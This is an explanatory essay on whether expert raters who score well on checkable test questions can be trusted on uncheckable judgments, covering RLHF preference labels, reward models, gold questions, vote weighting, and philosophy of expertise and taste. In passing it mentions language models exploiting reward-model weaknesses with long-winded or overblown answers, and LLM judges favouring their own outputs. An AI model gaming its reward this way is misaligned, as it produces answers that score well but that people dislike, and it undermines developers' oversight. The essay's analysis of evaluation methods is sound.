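# Whether experts who are accurate on checkable questions can be trusted on judgments that cannot be checked

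## How raters are tested and what their scores are used for

Expert raters judge work in a field they know, such as a physician who grades medical answers, a lawyer who compares two draft contracts, or a biologist who reviews research proposals. Companies that build AI systems hire many of them, and funding bodies and forecasting projects rely on them too. Employers usually test raters before trusting them, nearly always with checkable questions, whose correct answers the employer already knows or can establish without asking the rater. But the work itself often requires uncheckable judgments, such as which of two research plans is more promising, which essay is better, or what will happen in fifty years. These are uncheckable because nobody has an independent answer to compare with the rater's when it is needed, even if one exists.

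Suppose a company has two research plans in biology and enough money for one. It recruits forty biologists and gives each of them the same 50 questions with known answers: what a certain enzyme does, which control an experiment lacks, which of two published findings later failed to replicate. It keeps the eight with the best scores. Those eight then read both plans and say which is more promising, and the company funds that one. Comparing the plans is the target judgment, the one the company recruited the biologists to make. The company will probably never learn whether they chose well, because the other plan won't be carried out.

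The test's usefulness to the company depends on transfer, the extent to which raters who do better on checkable questions also do better on the target judgments. If transfer is strong, the eight selected biologists are better judges of the plans than eight chosen at random from the forty, but if there is none, the test is no better than random selection.

Forecasters face the same difficulty. Most questions on forecasting platforms have clear answers, such as who wins an election or how many cars a firm sells in a year. But the people who use forecasts often want to know something vaguer, such as how much value an organisation has created, or whether money does more good in one field of research than in another. Everyone could agree to treat an expert panel's verdict as the answer, but someone would still have to judge how far to trust the panel. The obvious evidence is its members' record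 on questions like elections and car sales.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Language models are trained using preference labels, each of which records which of two or more outputs a rater thinks better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma, and another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions change. The rater preferred the second. Anyone could check that answer, but the label would have the same form if the prompt had asked for a poem.

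Developers collect comparisons partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. From the labels they train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Often they start from a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that produces a score. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

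P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift towards exploiting weaknesses in the reward model with repetitive, long-winded or overblown answers that score well but that people dislike. No human has to read the responses as they are scored, because the reward model, which the developers fitted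 to the raters' labels, takes the raters' place.

Errors that the raters share affect the language model more than errors they make individually. The eight biologists' occasional misreadings of plans partly cancel out over many labels. But if all eight overrate fashionable methods, the reward model will learn to overrate them too, and the language model will learn to write plans that use them.

### Where a program can do the checking

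Some tasks need no rater because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a model's code against a set of tests, and use the result directly as the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that it works only where someone can verify outputs objectively, and that even there it usually captures a narrow part of quality. For example, a program that checks the final number does not measure whether the explanation was helpful.

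Developers use both rule-based checkers and learned reward models in training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a model trained with rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following. For tasks with no such check, the team trained a reward model on curated preference pairs. The reward model estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference response, and that estimate becomes the reward.

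Another way to save on raters is to have a language model make the comparisons. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, say this greatly reduces annotation costs, but they also list biases, including a preference for the judging model's own outputs and a sensitivity to an answer's position. Someone still has to judge whether the model's comparisons are good, and in open-ended work that is usually a human expert.

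In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, for example, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. Ideally they would have evaluated each plan by carrying it out, but that is slow and expensive, and impractical for many open-ended questions. Instead, they had a language model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a valid plan for each goal should meet. A copy of the original model then graded new plans by the share of requirements they satisfied, so the training needed no human labels. To find out whether the plans had improved, the team turned to machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the study and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. Those preferences show an improvement only if the experts can tell better plans from worse ones by reading them, which is also what the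 company wants its eight biologists to do.

### Qualification tests and gold questions

Employers test raters at two points. Before the work starts, they use a qualification test to decide who may do it. During the work, they score raters by mixing checkable questions, called gold questions, into each rater's ordinary queue.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, uses a simple qualification test. In the first stage, annotators sort ten science questions into sound and flawed, and they need eight correct answers to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for each question would pass this stage about once in 18 attempts. The later stages also use ten items, and all three annotators with PhDs passed them, as did 24 of 33 crowd workers. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks, required more: at least three years of practical experience, an examination in the expert's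 own domain, and then a trial annotation under the instructions used for the real work. The organisers excluded people who fell short on either proficiency or consistency. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the annotation vendors did the vetting, with skill assessments, a check of previous employers, and interviews by a recruiter or an AI system.

A qualification test for preference work is harder to build because there is no obvious answer key. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, reports that the project received 70 applications and chose annotators partly by their consistency with gold-standard evaluations. After a calibration phase, only those whose agreement with expert labels met a threshold went on to live annotation. The answer key was a set of expert judgments, so passing showed that an annotator judged like the project's experts but did not show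 whether those experts judge well.

It is hard to say how common such tests are for preference labels because developers disclose little. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of alignment practice, reports that Meta tested annotators for its Llama 2 model on grammar, reading comprehension, writing and grading responses, but could not establish whether the people who supplied the preference labels took these tests. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers in 2022 chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues with the model. They banned a small number who supplied very poor data, but deliberately did not filter by agreement on which answer was more helpful or harmless, because they hoped a larger and more diverse set of labels would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully filtered one.

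*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide that grew out of a workshop of annotation managers at Bloomberg, gives a rule of thumb that gold questions should make up at least 5% of the items in a queue and be indistinguishable from the rest. It recommends them as a training tool for objective projects, where the ways to annotate are strictly defined. For subjective projects, it instead suggests giving the same items to several annotators and then discussing their disagreements.

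### What employers do with the scores

The simplest use of a score is to decide whom to admit, as with the forty biologists, of whom eight are accepted and thirty-two are rejected. Scores from gold questions are also used to remove people who are already working. During the collection of preference labels for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the organisers removed annotators who failed attention tests two or more times. In all, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

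Removing raters can change the labels, and so what a reward model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This result does not show which verdicts were right.

Scores are also used to set pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract with a base wage and a bonus for annotators whose answers to gold questions pass a statistical test. But as the number of gold questions grows, a careful worker becomes almost certain of the bonus, and can then reduce their effort to just above the level the test requires.

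Finally, a developer can keep every rater but give some raters' labels more weight. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a common method, which multiplies the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β specific to each rater. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. When two responses lie one point apart, a rater with β = 0.5 picks the higher-scoring one 62% of the time, and a rater with β = 2 does so 88% of the time. Labels from a high-β rater therefore carry more information, and a developer can also use β to decide whom to ask. The survey notes that many of these methods assume a rater's expertise is the same in every context. If the company estimated β for each biologist from the 50 questions and then used it to weight their votes on the two plans, it would be implicitly assuming that expertise on the questions transfers to the plans.

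### Three claims that a good score might support

A good score shows at least that the rater is attentive. Some checks test only attention, such as an item with the instruction to select the first option, which requires reading but no biology. Attention is worth checking. In an experiment with 90 annotators on the crowdwork site Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues found that people who got every gold question right were also more accurate on the other comparisons. The gap was wider when the gold questions looked like ordinary comparisons than when they were bare instructions. But those other comparisons also had known answers, so the experiment did not test whether gold scores predict accuracy on work that cannot be checked.

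A good score may also show that the rater knows the field. The biologists' 50 questions and the domain examination in *Xpertbench* are meant to test this. A rater can't get 46 hard questions about enzymes and controls right just by being conscientious.

The third claim is that the rater's open-ended judgments are good, so that when one of the eight calls a plan more promising, it probably is. Attention and knowledge help with these judgments. An inattentive reader can miss a flaw in the plan, and someone unfamiliar with an assay won't know that it fails in living tissue. But a biologist can read carefully and know the field well, and still be a poor judge of which plan is more promising.

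Claims about a rater's expertise are easily confused with claims about commitment, because the same statistic is used for both. The statistical survey treats β as a matter of expertise, while the paper on gold questions uses it in the same formula for the annotator's level of commitment. That interpretation is explicit in the paper's second model, where the annotator either tosses a coin or labels as a fully committed person would, so the model can't represent someone who tries hard but judges badly.

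Employers have good reason to keep using tests with known answers to find out who is paying attention and who knows the subject. It is much less clear how well these tests measure judgment on open-ended questions. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) required experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation and to pass an interview, a background check, a training and a quiz. Experts from the relevant occupation then compared unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. When they disagreed, there was no answer key, and quiz scores could settle the matter only if they reflected judgment as well as knowledge.

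## The argument from test scores to trust, and its arithmetic

An employer who trusts a rater's open-ended judgments because of a good test score is relying on an argument, even if nobody has written it down. For the eight biologists, the conclusion is that their choice between the two research plans deserves more trust than the choice of eight people picked at random from the forty. To get there from their scores on the 50 questions, the company needs four premises:

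1. The score reflects stable skill.
2. There is something for the target judgment to be right about.
3. The skill that produces correct answers to the checkable questions also produces good target judgments.
4. Raters apply that skill to the real work as they do to the test questions.

If any one of them is false, the argument fails, however well the other three hold up.

First, a high score may be partly luck. Suppose all forty biologists are equally able, each with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. They would average 40 out of 50, but chance alone would spread their scores, and the top eight would average about 44. The company would think those eight were more able than the rest, but on a second test they would average about 40.

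Now suppose the scores are perfectly reliable, but the company hasn't decided whether "promising" means producing a drug within five years or opening a new field. Then neither plan is the more promising one, and there is no right choice for the better biologists to find. The premise requires only that a right answer exists, even if no one ever learns it.

Even if the scores are reliable and the choice between plans has a right answer, the high scorers may be the people who remember the most published biology. Choosing a plan means predicting the results of experiments nobody has run, and a good memory may not help much with that. A biologist who has the right skill might still not use it. She might spend an hour on the test because a job depends on it, but ten minutes on the plans because nobody can check her answer. Or she might recognise a rival's work in one of the plans and let that influence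 her choice.

Most of this is a matter of degree. A score can be partly luck, and the skill needed to answer the questions can be part of what it takes to judge the plans.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Specialists in educational testing have worked on a similar problem for decades, because examiners rarely care about the examination itself. A medical school, for example, wants to know how its students will treat patients. In Michael Kane's account of test validity, which he has developed since the early 1990s, people validate a particular interpretation or use of the scores rather than the test itself. They write out the inferences that lead from someone's performance on the test to the decision about that person, and then look for evidence for each one.

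Kane separates three inferences that come before the decision. Scoring goes from what the person did to a score. Generalization goes from the score on these questions to the score the person would get across all the questions the test could have contained. Extrapolation goes from there to performance outside the test. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on simulation-based and other tests, lists the kinds of evidence that support each inference. Evidence for scoring includes how the test's makers wrote the questions and trained the raters. Evidence for generalization includes the number of questions, how the makers sampled them, and how consistently people perform across them. Evidence for extrapolation includes how closely the test setting resembles the real one.

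In the biologists' case, scoring depends on whether the answer key is correct, for instance whether the finding marked as a failed replication really failed to replicate. Generalization depends on whether the same eight biologists would score highest on another 50 questions. Together, these two inferences cover the premise that the score reflects stable skill. Extrapolation covers the step from the questions to the plans, including whether the plans call for the same skill and whether the biologists use it.

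Separating these inferences is useful because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If biologists who get one question right tend to get the others right too, that supports generalization but not extrapolation. The company could add questions until the scores were almost perfectly reliable without learning anything more about how well anyone judges research plans.

Kane's account still needs the premise that there is a right answer. A medical school can follow its graduates into the hospital and see how their patients do, so it can usually assume that patients can be treated well or badly and that someone can observe the difference. A company that wants to know which plan is more promising can't assume that there is a right answer or that anyone can observe it.

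### Goldman's layperson

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, other experts' appraisals of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best evidence.

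But if laypeople can't judge claims in the field, it is hard to see how they could tell which of an expert's past claims were correct. Goldman answers that whether a layperson can assess a claim depends on when they consider it. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether that was true, but on the day itself, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to see. He calls a statement esoteric when a layperson cannot assess it and exoteric when they can, so the same statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time. Someone whose esoteric claims keep turning out to be true must have some knowledge or method that other people lack. Laypeople can then use the claims that have become checkable as evidence about claims that have not.

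Repairs work the same way. A car owner may have no idea what will fix the engine, but can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. Goldman also points out that success in such cases is rarely luck, because a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who planned the moon landing had no short list of options. A rater choosing between two answers, by contrast, has an even chance of guessing the better one. It would take 13 or 14 correct choices in a row to give as much evidence against luck as one correct choice among 10,000 equally likely options.

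The inference from a good record to trust on the next question depends on how Goldman defines an expert. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs in a domain and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions there. Expertise therefore transfers within a domain by definition, but it is hard to say where the domain ends. "What does this enzyme do?" and "Which of these plans is more promising?" both belong to biology, but the company needs to know whether they require the same expertise, and a layperson is badly placed to judge that.

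Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. He allows that someone who knows the evidence and the debates thoroughly but is largely wrong on the primary questions is still an expert in a weak sense. A test made up of settled findings and known failures to replicate may mainly detect this weaker expertise, while the choice between research plans is much closer to a primary question.

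He also acknowledges that people can't always use his method. A juror, for instance, can't look up expert witnesses' records. Where a few experts do have verified records, he thinks it is reasonable to place some trust in the people they have trained or recommended. But ratings and credentials rest on agreement with whoever awards them, as admission to the Polish annotation project did.

The eclipse example also shows the method's limit. The claim about 2130 eventually becomes exoteric, but people can never check whether the rejected research plan would have produced more.

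### What the company gains by selecting

When the premises hold only partly, we can calculate how useful a test still is. Three numbers describe each rater. S is the rater's true skill on checkable questions, meaning the average score they would get over endless similar tests. X is their score on the one test they took. Q is the quality of their target judgments. We measure all three in standard deviations from the pool's average, so an average rater is at 0 and, with the usual bell-shaped spread, a rater at 1 is better than about 84% of the others.

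The score X is a mixture of skill and luck. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, and this makes the correlation between X and S equal to √r. The correlation between S and Q is the transfer correlation, ρ. If luck on the test has nothing to do with the quality of someone's target judgments, the correlation between X and Q is the product of the two, ρ√r. If the relation is also a straight line, raters who score x standard deviations above average on the test lie, on average, ρ√r·x above average on the target. The selected raters' average x is known as the selection intensity, i. Therefore

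expected gain = i · ρ · √r

Keeping the top 20% of a large pool gives i = 1.40. (For exactly eight out of forty it is slightly lower, about 1.37.) The gains from keeping the top 20% are as follows, in standard deviations of target quality:

| Transfer correlation | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
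| ρ = 0.8 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

With a reliability of 0.8, which is respectable for a test, the company gains 1.00 standard deviations if ρ is 0.8 and 0.38 if ρ is 0.3. A rater 1.00 standard deviations above the original pool's average would be better than about 84% of that pool, and one 0.38 above would be better than about 65%. The practical benefit depends on how much raters differ. If the biologists pick the better plan 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a gain of 1.00 brings the selected group to 65%, and a gain of 0.38 brings it to about 62%.

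Test designers usually have most control over reliability, but it matters less than transfer. Doubling the test to 100 questions would raise r from 0.8 to about 0.89, and with ρ at 0.3 the gain would rise from 0.38 to 0.40. Keeping only the top 5% of a large pool would give a larger gain, 0.55, but would leave the company with two of its forty biologists. Even a rather unreliable test (r = 0.5) of a closely related skill gives nearly twice the gain of a perfect test of a loosely related one.

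The formula's most doubtful assumption is probably that judgment improves in a straight line with test score. Perhaps a biologist who knows too little can't judge a plan at all, while above a certain level further knowledge makes no difference. The test would then help to exclude the bottom ten, but the top eight would be no better than any eight of the remaining thirty. The figure of 1.40 also holds only if scores follow a bell curve, the company chooses by score alone, and everyone it chooses accepts the job. The formula gives the average gain per rater, and a panel of eight can gain less than this suggests if the test favours people who were trained in the same way and so make the same mistakes.

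### What the scores cannot reveal

The company cannot determine ρ from the test results. Two pools of forty biologists could produce the same forty answer sheets, even if the high scorers in one pool are also the best judges of research plans and judgment in the other is unrelated to scores. Any statistic the company calculates from the answer sheets would be the same for both pools, because the sheets contain no information about Q. Giving everyone a second test would improve the estimate of r but leave ρ as uncertain as before.

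The value of ρ could even be negative. The people who know the existing literature best might also be the most attached to its methods, in which case selecting them would do harm. Estimating ρ requires assessing at least some of the target judgments, or very similar ones, independently of the test.

The natural place to try this is among working raters, because they make the target judgments. But they have all passed the test, so they differ less in skill than the applicants did. This is called range restriction, and it makes the correlation look smaller.

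If ρ is 0.5 among all the applicants, differences in skill account for 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in target quality, and other things account for the remaining 75%. In a pool with half the spread of skill, the variation due to skill falls to a quarter, from 25 units to 6.25, while the other 75 units stay the same. Skill now accounts for 6.25 units out of 81.25, or about 7.7%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.28. Keeping only the top fifth of applicants on a perfectly reliable test would narrow the spread about this much, to slightly less than half of the original.

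The correlation was 0.5 among the applicants, where the employer used the entrance test, so an employer who found a correlation of only 0.28 among its staff would be wrong to decide that the test was hardly worth giving. A correlation can also be misleadingly high. A study that mixes professors with people who have never taken a biology course may find a high correlation, mostly because of the gap between the two groups. A company choosing among professors should expect a much lower one.

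Reliability also falls when the pool narrows, because the luck in the scores stays the same while the differences in skill shrink. Halving the spread of skill lowers a test's r from 0.8 to 0.5. If the employer then picked the top fifth of its staff with a second test of the same kind, the expected gain would be about 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 in the original pool. An analyst who knows the spread of skill in both pools can work back to the original correlation if the same straight line describes both pools.

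### Test scores as voting weights

A company also relies on transfer if it keeps all the raters and weights their votes by test score, but the assumption is harder to notice in a formula.

The standard model for combining raters comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in compiling patient records, even when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method might start by provisionally treating the majority answer on each item as true. It then repeats two steps until the estimates settle. The first step estimates how often each rater departs from the current answers, and in which direction. The second uses those error rates to revise the probabilities of the true answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. If some items are gold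 questions, their known answers can stay fixed throughout.

For each rater, the model estimates a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024), a paper on estimating people's ability from their answers, gives the example of people labelling pictures as dog, cat or rabbit. One entry in a person's table is the probability of answering "dog" when the picture shows a cat. In a simpler version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, each rater has a single accuracy for everything. In both versions, a rater has the same error pattern on all items. *HITSnDIFFs* points out that this makes the model unsuitable where every question can be different, as in a multiple-choice examination. It is hardly more suitable for a queue that mixes factual gold questions with comparisons of research plans, because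 it cannot represent a rater who is right 90% of the time on the gold questions and 65% of the time on the plans.

To see what this does to a vote, consider the rule for combining answers when each rater's accuracy, p, is known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with the proof, in 1982, that the best rule gives each rater a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds of being right:

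weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The proof requires that raters err independently and that the accuracies used are the true ones. A rater's β in the Bradley–Terry model is the same kind of weight, because it equals the log-odds that the rater picks the higher-scoring of two responses one point apart.

Suppose one rater is right on 90% of gold questions and three others are each right on 60%. The first gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. When the three agree and the first disagrees, the weighted vote goes to the first, and it would take six raters at 60% to change that. If the gold accuracies carry over to the target judgment, this is the correct result, because the first rater is right in about 73% of such splits. But if all four are really 65% accurate on the target judgment, the vote still goes to the first rater every time, even though the other three are right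 in about 78% of the splits, assuming independent errors and two answers that were equally likely beforehand.

Because the first rater outweighs the other three combined, the weighted vote always matches his answer. If the gold accuracies carry over, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time and an equal vote, with ties settled by a coin, is right 76% of the time. If all four raters are instead 65% accurate, the weighted vote is right 65% of the time and the equal vote 72%. So weighting helps a lot if skill transfers and otherwise does harm, but the gold scores are the same either way. Formal expert elicitation has the same problem when analysts derive performance weights from seed questions.

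The weights can be right even if accuracy transfers only partly. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that multiplying everyone's weight by the same number does not change the outcome. If the target judgment is simply harder, so that the log-odds of all four raters fall by half, the first rater drops from 90% to 75% and the others from 60% to 55%, and the original weights are still best. The weights become wrong when the raters' log-odds change by different proportions, as when someone is good at one kind of question and ordinary at another.

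A later model called GLAD allows for the harmless change, in which some items are easier than others, but not for the harmful one, in which a rater's ability varies from item to item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's probability that a rater labels an item correctly as 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β (a different quantity from the β in Bradley–Terry) is how easy the item is. Each rater has only one α, so as long as β is positive, the rater with the higher α is more likely to be right on any given item. The 2026 paper discusses both GLAD and the Dawid–Skene model as ways to combine labels from several language models, so the assumption of one ability per rater, first used for purely human panels, now also appears in work on language models.

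The weights also depend on the other premises. A rater who answers all ten gold questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives that rater an infinite weight. But a rater whose true accuracy is 80% would get all ten right about one time in nine. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* therefore treats estimated accuracies separately from known ones.

Another weak point is the assumption that raters are independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model that, once the true label is given, one rater's answer gives no further information about another's. Goldman gives the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their number adds nothing to his credibility. If the three raters at 65% had learned the same rule of thumb from the same teacher and always answered alike, they would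 count as one vote, and if the fourth rater disagreed with them, either side would be equally likely to be right. Shared errors do more damage when there are no gold questions, because the model then estimates accuracy from agreement, and the raters who share the common error appear accurate.

Finally, the model assumes that each item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two collections of ratings known as DICES, one with 58 to 75 raters per item and the other with 104 to 123. The model gave a single label more than 99% probability on 92% of the items in the first collection and 98% in the second, even though the raters disagree. For example, if 110 independent raters, each 60% accurate, split 65 to 45, the odds in favour of the majority are 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to one. That is the right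 conclusion if there is a true answer and the raters are independent. If the raters simply want different things, the 45 have not made a mistake, and the near-certainty comes from the model's assumptions.

### Estimating accuracy from a few checked decisions

Experts can also be scored on their real decisions instead of separate test questions. Many experts leave a long record of decisions, a few of which somebody has later checked. For example, a panel of physicians can establish the correct diagnosis for a patient, but this is too expensive to do for most patients. Experts also usually handle different cases, so they can't be compared on the same ones. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) presents a method for this situation.

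The method first trains a model of each expert to predict that expert's yes-or-no decisions from case features such as symptoms and blood tests. Where the correct answer is known, the model is trained on that answer instead of the expert's decision. To assess one radiologist, the method has the models of all the other radiologists vote on each of her cases. Her quality score is the share of cases on which she agrees with the vote, with more weight on cases where the models are confident. Earlier work by Geva and Saar-Tsechansky had shown that such scores rank experts roughly by their true accuracy, but the top-ranked radiologist could still be right 95% of the time or 70%.

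Dong and colleagues pool the checked cases and create artificial experts whose accuracy they set. For an artificial expert who is right 80% of the time, they take the correct answers and reverse a random 20% of them. They make 101 of these experts, with accuracies from 50% to 100%, compute a quality score for each, and fit a straight line that converts scores into accuracies. They use the line to estimate the real experts' accuracy, repeat the procedure ten times, and average the results. They also calculate the share of correct answers among each expert's checked decisions. The final estimate is whichever of these two estimates seems to have the smaller error, or a blend if neither is clearly better. They report improvements of up to 88% over the best alternative when few correct answers are available.

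The method measures experts partly by their agreement with models of their colleagues, so a mistake that most radiologists make can count in a radiologist's favour. The artificial experts do not correct for this, because they err at random. The method also assumes that every decision has a right answer and that the checked cases come from the same distribution as the unchecked ones. The second assumption implies that the same skill produces both kinds of answer, so the method cannot test that premise. The assumption is reasonable if a hospital picks the cases for its panel at random, but less so if the panel sees only disputed cases, or only those in which an operation later revealed the tumour. It is false for the biologists, because 50 questions about enzymes, controls and replications are not a random sample of choices between research plans.

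## What it means to be right when no answer can be checked

A company that asks eight biologists which research plan is more promising assumes that there is a right answer. The methods for weighting the biologists' votes depend on the same assumption. Whether it is reasonable depends on why nobody can check the answer, and there are at least four possible reasons.

### Four reasons why nobody can check

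Some questions can't be checked now but can be later. Suppose the company asks each biologist how likely it is that a drug now in early trials will be on sale by 2032. Anyone will be able to score the replies in 2032, just as anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check Goldman's eclipse. Accuracy means the same here as on the 50 test questions. A biologist who said 80% will have done better than one who said 30% if the drug is on sale, and worse if it isn't. Transfer is an ordinary correlation between test scores and these later results, so a researcher can measure it by waiting. But the company wants to choose its raters now, and for a question about the next fifty years, everyone involved may die before the answer is known.

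In other cases somebody could establish the answer, but nobody wants to spend the time or money it would take. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts to compare long reports that AI systems had written in answer to research questions, mostly in computer science. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. When the experts also had to mark irrelevant passages and check citations, it took 90 minutes, though they checked only five to eight central claims per report. A rater who says a report's citations are sound is right if a complete check would confirm it, whether or not anyone does the check. An employer could pay for complete checks on a random sample of reports and see whether the raters with the best test scores were right more often.

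The choice between research plans can be a case of this kind, but only after the company has decided what "promising" means. If the more promising plan is the one that would get a drug into trials sooner, the company could in principle fund both and see which one does.

Some questions seem to have a factual answer but no agreed way to find it, such as whether a patient who can't communicate is in pain. Suppose a hospital shows nurses videos of patients who can speak, and scores the nurses on how closely they guess the pain that the patients report. It then asks the best nurses about a patient who can't report anything. A nurse's judgment is accurate if it matches what that patient feels. The transfer correlation, ρ, also has a definite value, but measuring it directly would require the missing answers. The hospital has to argue indirectly that the nurses' skill carries over, perhaps from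 evidence that pain produces the same facial movements in patients who can communicate and those who can't. Patients who later regain their speech could provide a partial check if they remember what they felt, but they may differ from patients who never regain it.

Finally, the question may be one of taste or value, such as which of two poems is better or whether it is wrong to eat meat. People disagree about whether such questions have right answers at all. Accuracy could mean predicting which poem a particular group of readers will prefer, which a survey can check. It could also mean agreeing with the best critics, or knowing a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Each meaning gives a different ρ, and a rater might do well by one and badly by another. If there is no right answer in any sense, ρ is undefined rather than zero, because there is no quality of judgment for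 the test scores to correlate with.

### The wine tasters and the key

The philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* is still the best-known argument that some people's taste is better than others'. It starts with the view Hume wants to resist. On that view, a thousand different feelings about a poem can all be right, because feelings are not about anything beyond themselves. Opinions are about something outside themselves, so when a thousand people hold different opinions on one matter of fact, only one of them can be right.

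Hume replies that nobody believes this when the works differ greatly in quality. He thinks anyone who ranked John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He considers it just as absurd to rank Bunyan equal to Addison, but many readers today would put Bunyan first.

To explain what better taste consists of, he borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives once tasted a hogshead of wine that had an excellent reputation. One said it was good, except for a slight taste of leather. The other also said it was good, except for a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them, but when the cask was empty, people found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

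The key shows that both men had tasted something real that the others had missed. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because leather and iron are not obvious guesses about a wine. The key also shows that neither palate was perfect, since each man noticed only one of the two tastes.

But the men also said that the wine was good, and the key has no bearing on that. Nor does it show that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Someone who couldn't taste the leather might have enjoyed the wine more than they did, and Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner. Another drinker who noticed the leather and liked it would do as well as Sancho's relative on any test of detecting leather, but would still disagree with him about the wine.

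Hume uses the story to separate being right from being able to prove it. He says the two men's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. This is clearly true of their ability to detect the leather, which was in the wine whether or not anyone looked. To extend the point to poetry, Hume needs to show that a poem contains something for a critic to detect, and that detecting it makes the critic's verdict better.

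Hume finds both in human nature. He thinks certain qualities naturally please people whose faculties are in good order, and critics can learn which ones by studying works that have pleased readers for centuries. The general rules they arrive at serve the same purpose as the key. If a bad critic accepts a rule because it explains his enjoyment of one poem, and someone shows him that it also applies to a poem he did not enjoy, Hume says the critic must conclude that the fault lies in himself. A stubborn critic could reply that the second poem shows the rule to be wrong, whereas the bystanders who had laughed could not dispute the key on a thong in this way.

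Besides delicacy, Hume requires a good critic to have good sense, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Whether someone has these five qualities is a question "of fact, not of sentiment", so in principle an examiner could test for them all. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics. If being right about a poem just means agreeing with that verdict, then judgments about poems can be right or wrong. Qualities that an examiner can check would also lead to good verdicts by definition, much as expertise transfers by definition in Goldman's strong sense of "expert".

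Even so, Hume thinks the standard cannot settle differences that come from age or temperament when neither person is at fault. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. An employer who scored two excellent critics on whether they preferred Ovid or Horace might only be measuring their ages.

### Why other people should care what good critics enjoy

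The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care that people with fine perception, long practice and no prejudice enjoy some works more than others. Hume's definition leaves this question open. A man who likes popular ballads already enjoys them, and it isn't obvious what he gains by learning that an ideal critic would be bored.

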